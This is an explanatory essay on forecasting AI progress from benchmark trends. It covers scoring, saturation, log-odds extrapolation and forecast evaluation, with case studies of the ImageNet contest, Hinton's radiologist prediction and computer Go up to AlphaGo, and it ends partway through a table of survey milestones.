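# AI Benchmark Progress since the Early 2010s as a Basis for Forecasting

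## What a benchmark trend is and what extrapolating it assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks might be photographs to label, mathematics problems to solve or software bugs to fix. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can plot the best score at each date, and the line through those points is a benchmark trend. Many of these trends have risen quickly since the early 2010s. Forecasters extend them to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in a year or in ten, and some of their forecasts have been right while others have been wrong. The reliability of such a forecast depends on how the scores are produced and on what has to stay the same for the trend to continue.

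### Where a score comes from

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, one of its examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct if it equals the stored one. The score is the share of correct answers, so a model that answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 40%.

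That number still depends on how repeated attempts are scored. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, four attempts at each of 116 physics questions. On average 78.7% of its answers were right, but it solved 91.4% of the questions at least once, and either figure could be reported as its score. Scores also vary by chance. For n independent questions, the standard error of a score s is about √(s(1 − s)/n), or 2.2 percentage points for a score of 40% on 500 questions, so two models a few points apart may be equally good. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

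The ceiling is the highest score a test allows in practice, and it is often below 100% because some stored answers are wrong or some questions have no clear answer. The 116 physics questions were what remained of a set of 202 from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many fields. Before physicists audited the set, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47.3% on it. Part of the rise to 78.7% comes from dropping questions, since the auditors looked for flaws only in those where all the model's attempts had been marked wrong. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, allows a cleaner comparison because experts repaired 29 problems and dropped only one. The same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Faulty marking can also lower the ceiling. On another of the six benchmarks in the audit, a grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the stored answer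 was (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity.

Researchers often compare an AI model's score with a human baseline, which is the score or completion time of people given the same tasks. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images and found no human baseline in 52 of them. It also ran its own test, with 153 people and 960 image-question pairs, which showed that the baseline depends on how people are tested. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the lower score and 6 beat the higher one. If AI scores on a test rise by 20 points a year, a 14-point difference in the baseline moves the date of "human-level performance" by about eight months.

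Which people take the test also matters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. That standard is sensible for general abilities, but it would set a very low bar for graduate physics, where a comparison with physicists would be more suitable.

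### Why a bounded score has to flatten

No model can score above 100%, so rising scores must eventually slow down even if models keep improving at a steady pace. The research organisation Epoch AI describes three stages. A model much too weak for a test scores at the floor, which is 0% on many tests but 25% where the model can guess among four options. A model much too strong scores at or near the top. Scores track ability only between these extremes, and the full curve is S-shaped. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling and to each other that it no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

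A common way to extend such a path is to convert scores to log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction,

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The value is 0 at a score of 50%, negative below that and positive above it, and it has no upper or lower limit. A logistic curve, the usual kind of S-curve, becomes a straight line on this scale, and a forecaster can extend that line without predicting a score above 100%.

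If a test score rises from 20% to 40% in a year, its log-odds rise from ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 to ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, a step of 0.98. Adding the same step three more times gives 0.58, 1.56 and 2.54. Converting these log-odds values back to scores with 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the log-odds, gives 64%, 83% and 93%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a test with a 90% ceiling, using ln(p / (0.9 − p)) instead of ln(p / (1 − p)).

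| Year | Straight line | Constant step in log-odds | The same, with a ceiling of 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| 4 | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| 5 | 120% | 97% | 88% |

The choice of method hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead from the middle of the range, because 60%, 64% and 62% are within the error of many tests. It matters much more near the ends. If scores on a test rise from 5% to 10%, a straight line continues to 15%, 20% and 25%, while a constant step in log-odds gives 19%, 33% and 51%. These larger figures are also less reliable, because a score of 5% on a test of 100 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, and a small error in the starting score changes the step considerably.

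### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

A forecaster knows roughly what the maximum test score is. Other measures of AI progress, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete, have no obvious maximum, so the forecaster has to judge whether growth will continue at all. Early data help very little with this. In the table below, all three columns start at 1 and reach 2 after a year. One then keeps doubling, and the other two follow S-curves with ceilings of 100 and 50.

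| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 21.0 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 40.7 | 29.8 |
| 7 | 128.0 | 58.1 | 37.6 |

Someone who has measured the quantity up to year 3, with an error of about half a unit, has no good reason to prefer one column over another. By year 7, the largest forecast is more than three times the smallest.

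Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use the equation of the logistic curve to explain why nobody can recover its ceiling from early data. The speed of growth is k × y × (1 − y/L), where y is the quantity, k its growth rate and L its ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential and L has almost no effect on the data. Some S-curves grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, so even unlimited, perfect measurements from the first half would not reveal the ceiling.

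Forecasters in other fields have repeatedly run into this problem. For decades, people have fitted curves to oil production and announced an imminent global peak, while production went on rising. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used an S-curve to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide; by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Both forecasts underestimated growth because, according to *Forecasting*, a survey of forecasting methods by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure permits. So a fitted curve that shows AI progress about to level off is weak evidence that it will, and a good exponential fit is also weak evidence that it won't.

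### The three assumptions behind an extended trend

Whatever curve they choose, anyone who extends a benchmark trend and draws a conclusion about AI from it assumes that the measure will keep its meaning, that the causes of past gains will continue, and that the score represents the ability that matters. Each of the nine cases that follow, from the ImageNet image-recognition contest to measured work inside AI companies, tests one or more of these assumptions.

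A benchmark can keep its name while what it measures changes. This can happen through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which turns a test of reasoning partly into a test of memory. A chart of scores doesn't show this change. It can also happen when people change how they run and mark the test. For example, the company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on the 70 problems in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. Ansari and colleagues tested the same model on 56 of those problems with the wording unchanged, but they used a different grader and answers derived by their own experts, and the model scored 82.6%. The two sets of problems are not identical, so the 50-point gap isn't purely due to marking, but a forecaster who put both results on one chart would see what looks like years of progress.

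The horizontal axis of a trend chart usually shows dates, but the passage of time doesn't itself improve models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts scores from the release dates of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It uses the date as a stand-in for the computing power used in training and the quality of the algorithms, which had been growing together. This works as long as both keep growing at about their previous pace. A shortage of chips or money could slow the trend, and a new source of gains could speed it up. By February 2025, when the paper was written, developers had already begun to improve results by letting models compute for longer before answering. The method left this out, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative as a result.

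The last assumption concerns validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. This assumption can fail even if the forecast of the score is perfect. Under 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, and the rest relied at least partly on material such as exam questions, mock websites and invented dialogues. Small features of such material can affect what a score measures. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

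Social scientists call an ability such as mathematical reasoning a construct, meaning that it cannot be measured directly the way height can. One way to check tests of an ability is to see whether their results agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes this a condition for trusting the tests, and adds that the pattern of agreement should distinguish one ability from another. Agreement seems necessary but not sufficient. If every test in a group consists of short questions with one right answer, the scores can agree very well and still provide little evidence about performance on a month-long project.

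### How to judge a forecast

The simplest forecast is a point estimate, a single number such as "64% next year". Its error is its distance from the actual result. A forecaster can roughly estimate the likely error in advance by backtesting, which means fitting the method to older data and predicting newer data that are already known. Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models. The typical (root-mean-square) error was between 8 and 13 points for five methods and about 20 for the sixth. Those figures come from few data points, because only models that set a new best score counted. A backtest also cannot include the effect of a cause that has yet to appear.

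A more useful forecast adds an interval and a probability, such as "an 80% chance that the score will be between 50% and 75%". A very wide interval is nearly always right but nearly useless, so a fair scoring rule has to penalize width as well as misses. The interval score in Petropoulos and colleagues does both. For an interval with a stated probability of 1 − α, the score is the interval's width plus, if the result falls outside, 2/α times the distance by which it missed. Lower is better. If the result is 55%, the interval from 50% to 75% scores 25, its width. A narrower interval from 60% to 68%, also given with 80% confidence, scores 8 for its width plus 10 × 5 = 50 for the miss, or 58 in all. The penalty for misses matters in practice because forecasters tend to state intervals that are too narrow.

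Whether a forecast error of five points is good or bad depends on how large an error a simple rule would have made, so forecasters compare their results with one. The usual rule is to predict no change, which means forecasting that next year's score will equal this year's. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) argues that nobody can meaningfully assess a more complex model without this comparison. In one study of eight businesses, which Petropoulos and colleagues cite, 52% of the forecasts failed to beat even this simple rule.

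For a benchmark in the steep part of its curve, a forecast of no change is too easy to beat, and a better baseline is a forecast of the same change as last year. For the test that went from 20% to 40%, the no-change forecast for the next year is 40% and the same-change forecast is 60%. If the result is 55%, the log-odds forecast of 64% is off by 9 points, which is better than the no-change forecast (15 points) but worse than the same-change forecast (5 points). Near the ceiling, the no-change forecast is the harder one to beat. The term "naive forecast" can mislead because statisticians use it for the no-change forecast, whereas *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses it for an extension of the past trend over three years.

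One result can't show whether a forecaster is good. If a forecaster gives many intervals an 80% chance of containing the result, about four in five should contain it, and checking this takes dozens of forecasts. There are rarely that many forecasts about AI benchmarks, and they are far from independent, because a single new training method can push ten scores above their intervals in the same year.

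## Image recognition: the ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2017

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, researchers held a yearly contest on part of it, in which programs named the objects in photographs. The winning error fell from 28.2% to about 2.3%, and most of that fall came after 2012, when one team entered a new kind of program. This series of results is short, but it covers the test from its early years to saturation and includes a clear break in the trend.

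### The contest and the forecast it would have supported

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, set out the rules. Every team could train its program on the same 1.2 million or so labelled photographs, which covered 1,000 classes. The program then labelled at least 100,000 test photographs whose correct labels the organisers held back. Each photograph had only one stored label, even if it showed several things, so a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. To allow for this, a program could give five labels per photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matched:

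error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of photographs and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for photograph i matches the stored label and 1 if it doesn't.

The table gives the winning errors alongside three extrapolations. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' slides for the last contest, is the source for the 2015 to 2017 errors. The first two extrapolations extend the change from 2010 to 2011, one as a straight line and the other as a constant step in log-odds. The third extends the change from 2012 to 2013 in log-odds.

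| Year | Winning top-5 error | Straight line from 2010–11 | Log-odds from 2010–11 | Log-odds from 2012–13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | | | |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 23.4% | 23.5% | |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 21.0% | 21.4% | |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 18.6% | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 5.7% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 3.9% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 11.4% | 14.3% | 2.7% |

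A forecast that extended the first two results would have been 7 points too high for 2012 and 13 or 14 points too high for 2015. Chance explains little of these errors, because with 100,000 test photographs the standard error is only about 0.14 points. They came mainly from a change in method. Earlier winners computed hand-designed features and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, now called AlexNet, which learned its own features from the pixel values. It had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the team trained it on graphics processors.

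Without it, the lowest error in 2012 would have been 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. That was the result of the runner-up, which used the older methods. For those methods, a forecast of no change would have been almost exact, while the straight line predicted a modest improvement that didn't happen. The organisers had replaced 90 classes with dog breeds that year, which may have made the test a little harder.

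How far AlexNet was ahead of the trend depends on the scale used for the error rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of a research project that looks for sudden jumps in technology, puts the jump at 3 years of progress at the earlier rate using the raw error, 4 years using its logarithm and 6 years using its reciprocal. There are only two earlier results, too few to show which scale is right.

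After the break, extrapolation worked much better. The log-odds forecast from the 2012 and 2013 results was never off by much more than 2 percentage points, and it came within half a point for 2017. It was less accurate in relative terms, with a 2015 forecast more than 50% above the actual error rate. A straight line through the same two results would have produced a negative error rate by 2016. The log-odds forecast did well because the gains kept coming from the same source, convolutional networks, which most teams had adopted by 2013 and nearly all by 2014. Effort also grew, with entries rising from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016, according to Park and colleagues.

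### Whether past records predict the next one

Nothing in the contest results of 2010 and 2011 pointed to AlexNet, but a forecaster can still ask how large the next improvement on a benchmark usually is, and how often it is much larger. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) tried to answer this in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. They started with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has many records. Their data held 1,731 speedrunning records in 25 categories, while no machine-learning benchmark had more than 14. Speedrunning improvements shrank along a power law, so their size was proportional to the number of previous records raised to a fixed negative power.

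They then fitted the same pattern to machine-learning results up to November 2021:

ln(improvement) = α + β × ln(t),

where t counts the records so far and the improvement is the fall in the log-odds of the error. The average estimates were α = −1.545 and β = −0.573. A typical first improvement is therefore e^(−1.545) = 0.21, a typical second one is 0.14 and a typical tenth is 0.06.

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla left out the final improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. The model's error was 16.9%, against 24.0% for the no-change forecast, on a measure that gives large misses extra weight. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, and the data were too noisy to show which version was better.

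The power-law model beat the no-change forecast, but this was fairly easy because the test contained only cases in which somebody broke the record, so the no-change forecast was always wrong. The machine-learning test also didn't cover when the next record would come, which a forecaster in 2011 would have wanted to know. On the speedrunning records, the model did only slightly better than a harder baseline, the average of recent improvements, and the difference was not statistically significant. The machine-learning series were too short for a good comparison.

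The model is more useful for judging how surprising a jump is. If the yearly winners count as the sequence of records, AlexNet was the second improvement, and it lowered the log-odds by 0.57, about four times the typical 0.14. The fitted spread is so wide that a second improvement at least that large has more than a one in ten chance of occurring. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one in fifty improvements is over ten times as large as recent ones. So on their figures, a jump like AlexNet's was unlikely on any given benchmark, but a few dozen benchmarks should produce several.

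### The 5% human figure

The contest's human baseline came almost entirely from one person. Karpathy, one of the contest's organisers, writes that people jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet, and that labelling the images took "a lot of learning about dog breeds". Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, and had a top-5 error of 5.1%. Another practised on 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%.

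People who hadn't practised did much worse. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the same task and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. Contest winners passed these human scores in different years:

| People | Top-5 error | First contest winner below it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 |
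| Annotator with 100 practice images | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Annotator with 500 practice images | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Both annotators, counted right if either was | 2.4% | 2017 |

The last row is generous to people, since it allows two of them ten guesses between them, and it rests on only 204 images.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, below the human figure of 5.1%. The human figure comes from 1,500 images and has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference is too small to show which was better. ResNet, which won the 2015 contest, beat the human figure more clearly, with an error of 3.57%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet with being the first to beat it.

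Beating the human error rate on ImageNet did not amount to human-level vision, as the mistakes on each side show. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors of the better annotator and of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. About 37% of the human errors were confusions between similar kinds of dog, bird, monkey or snake, and another 24% came from not realising that the right class was on the list. These are mostly gaps in knowledge of the 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet made about a fifth of its errors on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and others on drawings, statues and photographs with colour filters. The annotator made no errors because an object was small or thin, and none on drawings or statues. A program could therefore beat the annotator's 5.1% error rate by being very good at dog breeds while still failing on pictures that people find easy. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned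 that its result did not mean machines saw better than people in general.

### New test images and new labels

By the end of the decade researchers had been tuning their models on the same images for years, so some of the gains might have been specific to those images. Two studies tested this, and both used top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess, on the 50,000 images of the public validation set instead of the contest's secret test set.

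Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and period as the originals and gave paid online workers the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for a wide range of models. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the contest winner five years earlier. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and their new scores lay close to a line:

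new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Since the slope is above 1, a gain of one point on the old images went with a slightly larger gain on the new ones. If researchers had only fitted their models to the old test images, the later models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, but they lost slightly less than the earlier models. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were a little harder, and they could recover the original accuracies by choosing only the easiest candidates. Forecasters could therefore rely on the trend in ImageNet scores but not on their level, because the choice of photographs could make the same models look five years better or worse.

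*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) notes that Engstrom and colleagues later traced the 11-to-14-point drop to a statistical bias in the selection of the new images. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the models failed on ordinary new photographs.

Beyer and colleagues kept the old images and replaced the labels. They collected candidate labels from several models, asked five people about each one, and accepted every label that fitted. The original labels were right 90.02% of the time when judged by the new ones, and two models already did better, at 90.54% and 90.55%. A one-point gain on the old labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

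Some of the newer models' gains came from learning patterns in how the images were labelled. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the stored one about 30% of the time. Two of the stronger models matched it 71% of the time. Recht and colleagues had copied the labelling process, so a model that had learned these patterns would score higher on both the original images and Recht's. This explains how the gains could carry over fully to Recht's images but only by half to Beyer's labels.

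Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found still more wrong labels when they had trained annotators relabel the whole validation set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. A third of the images had several valid labels. The contest's organisers had found only 5 errors in 1,500 test images. Part of the difference probably arose because the original workers judged one proposed label at a time, so they could accept "quill" for a picture of a feather boa.

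Volkov and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2026. It scored 72.5% on the original labels and 77.6% on the new ones, while EVA-02, a model trained specifically for this kind of task, scored about 91% on both. GPT-5.4's score on the original labels is below the 78.3% of the 2015 ResNet, so using ImageNet to track AI in general would misleadingly suggest that the field had regressed.

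### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three developers, made the best-known forecast to come out of this progress. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The forecast extrapolated from naming objects in photographs to finding disease in scans, and then from reading scans to doing a radiologist's job. ImageNet scores gave some support for the first step but none for the second.

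The five years ended in 2021, and hospitals still wanted more radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. The clinic was using AI widely by then, mostly to help its radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time reading images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, which no image benchmark measures.

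Hinton was more accurate about image reading itself. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of breast-cancer screening, with about 106,000 women, in The Lancet. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

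The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show how well AI would do alone. It suggests why better image reading by AI hasn't replaced radiologists. If AI cut all of a radiologist's reading time by 44%, and reading took a third of the working week, it would free about 15% of the week. A modest rise in the number of scans could fill that time. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

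## Go and other games: forecasts made before and after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Two years earlier, well-informed people had guessed that such a win was about ten years away. People still disagree about whether AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go or forecasters had misread the trend.

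### Elo ratings and handicap stones

A Go program's results depend on its opponents, so a plain percentage of wins means little. Elo ratings correct for this. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the share of games that the stronger player should win is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76%, and a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 91%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. Elo ratings have no maximum, so their trend doesn't have to flatten the way a test score does as it nears 100%.

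Go players also have ranks. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu, work down to 1 kyu, and then climb from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale with smaller steps. The weaker player in a game can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Each stone makes up for a difference of roughly one amateur rank.

### The trend before AlphaGo

According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), the first Go program dates from 1968, and programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Progress was slow because the standard method from chess worked badly for Go. A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores each resulting position with a formula, but nobody could write a good formula for judging who is ahead in an unfinished game of Go.

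In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom got around this with Monte Carlo tree search, which he used in his program Crazy Stone. To judge a move, the program plays out the game many times with largely random moves and counts the wins. It then runs more playouts for moves that have won often or that it has rarely tried, building a tree of promising lines. GNU Go, which uses older methods, is ranked 5 kyu on the online server KGS. By 2012 Zen, which used the new method, had reached 6 dan, ten ranks higher.

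Programs also began to win handicap games against professionals:

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-hsun | 7 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio | 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | 4 |

A straight line through the handicaps in the 2008 and 2012 games reaches zero stones in early 2015. A line through the 2008 and 2014 games reaches zero in the second half of 2018, and a line through the 2012 and 2014 games never does. Each handicap comes from a single game against a different person, so these games give no good reason to prefer one line over the others.

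Forecasts at the time also varied widely. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off (Brundage, 2016, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*). Brundage adds that progress on the KGS Go server slowed in the following years, so an updated forecast would probably have been later and less accurate.

In a Wired article of May 2014, the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "I think maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that if this continued they might beat the human world champion in about a decade.

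Some experts expected superhuman Go sooner. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Around the same time, specialists at a game-AI meeting generally thought that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

### AlphaGo's matches and its hardware

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. One proposed moves, and the other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained them on human games from KGS and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself.

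In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion, in all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. If a win against any professional counts, what Coulom forecast would take ten years took 17 months. Bostrom's forecast specified the world champion, which could mean Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in March 2016, or Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, who lost in May 2017. Either date is much earlier than "about a decade" from 2014. Strictly speaking, though, Bostrom's forecast wasn't wrong, because it assumed that progress would continue at one dan a year, and it did not.

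The version that played Fan ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs). The largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program Brundage could find. For the match against Lee, DeepMind used 48 of Google's own neural-network chips.

In its Nature paper, DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that played Fan at 3,140 Elo, while Lee was at about 3,500. On those ratings, that version would have won about 11% of its games against Lee. The day before the Lee match, Brundage published an extrapolation based on DeepMind's measurements of how AlphaGo's rating rose with more GPUs at two seconds per move. He extended that trend to the equivalent of about five minutes per move and got a rating roughly equal to Lee's. AlphaGo's win only weakly supports this method, because DeepMind had also improved the program in the months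 between the two matches.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, takes AlphaGo as evidence that AI can advance in sudden jumps, according to Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. According to an argument quoted there, AlphaGo "broke trends on Go performance" even though it added few new ideas to earlier AI technology. If so, gradual progress in the underlying technology would not guarantee gradual progress in performance. Brundage thinks that the jump looks smaller after adjusting for hardware, data and effort, and that nobody had modelled the trend well enough to say whether AlphaGo departed from it.

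AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such a jump by dividing the improvement by the previous yearly rate and subtracting the years that actually passed. Jumps of more than ten years count as substantial. Of the 38 technological trends examined, 20 had at least one substantial jump, though AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain them. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the ratings of chess programs had no substantial jumps from 1984 to 2018, and even a four-year jump in 2008 stood out. Go is not among the 21 completed case studies, but the same calculation is possible with DeepMind's figures.

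In the Nature paper, Crazy Stone had an Elo rating of 1,929, and AlphaGo, running on a single machine with eight GPUs, had a rating of 2,890. AlphaGo won 77% of its games when Crazy Stone started with four extra stones. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 210 points, so the four stones offset about 750 of the original 961 points, or 188 per stone. Dividing each Elo lead by 188 gives a rough number of stones. At Bostrom's rate of one dan a year, this is also the number of years of progress.

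| AlphaGo version | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at one dan a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One machine, 1 GPU | 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 252 | 1.3 |
| One machine, 8 GPUs | 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 961 | 5.1 |
| The version that played Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 1,211 | 6.4 |

AI Impacts would not count any of these as substantial. The last one is about as large as the jump AI Impacts found for AlexNet in image recognition on its most generous scale. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If a forecaster assumes half a dan a year because of the slowdown after 2012, the version that played Fan was 13 years ahead.

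The choice of rival programs matters less. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly held 7 dan on KGS, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Using it instead of Crazy Stone would reduce each lead by about one stone. Facebook's program darkforest had also used neural networks to gain two or three dan within months, though it reached only 5 dan. Deep learning was therefore already speeding up progress in computer Go before the public knew about AlphaGo.

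Holding computing power fixed shrinks the jump the most. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs, so the closest match is the version of AlphaGo with one GPU, which was only slightly stronger. Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because the largest version of darkforest had 64 GPUs and was still weaker than Crazy Stone. Better methods later more than made up for a smaller machine. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had won all 100 games against the version that beat Lee, while running on 4 of Google's chips instead of 48.

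AlphaGo was several years ahead of the trend for when a program would beat the best humans, but there is much weaker evidence of a jump in how well the methods performed at a given level of computing power. The main change was in effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two, and forecasters could not have predicted from a curve fitted to small teams' work that a large company would join in. Brundage recommends making separate forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware.

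### The game milestones in the 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016, just after AlphaGo's match against Lee, that asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The survey's wording, preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, counted a milestone as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

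The Go milestone was to "defeat the best Go players" while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". Without the limit on training games, the researchers would seem to have predicted for the 2030s something that AlphaGo had already done in March. They were told in the survey that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and that Lee had played about 50,000 in his life.

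For StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game in which players can't see everything their enemies do, a program had to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time when "given a video of the screen". One milestone for the old Atari video games was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The other was to beat beginners at half of the games after "only 20 minutes of training play time", again without game-specific knowledge.

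Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts against public results up to February 2023 and judged that none of the four had come true. The table gives two versions of the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of success.

| Milestone | Grace and colleagues' combined forecast | Median answer used by Levermore |
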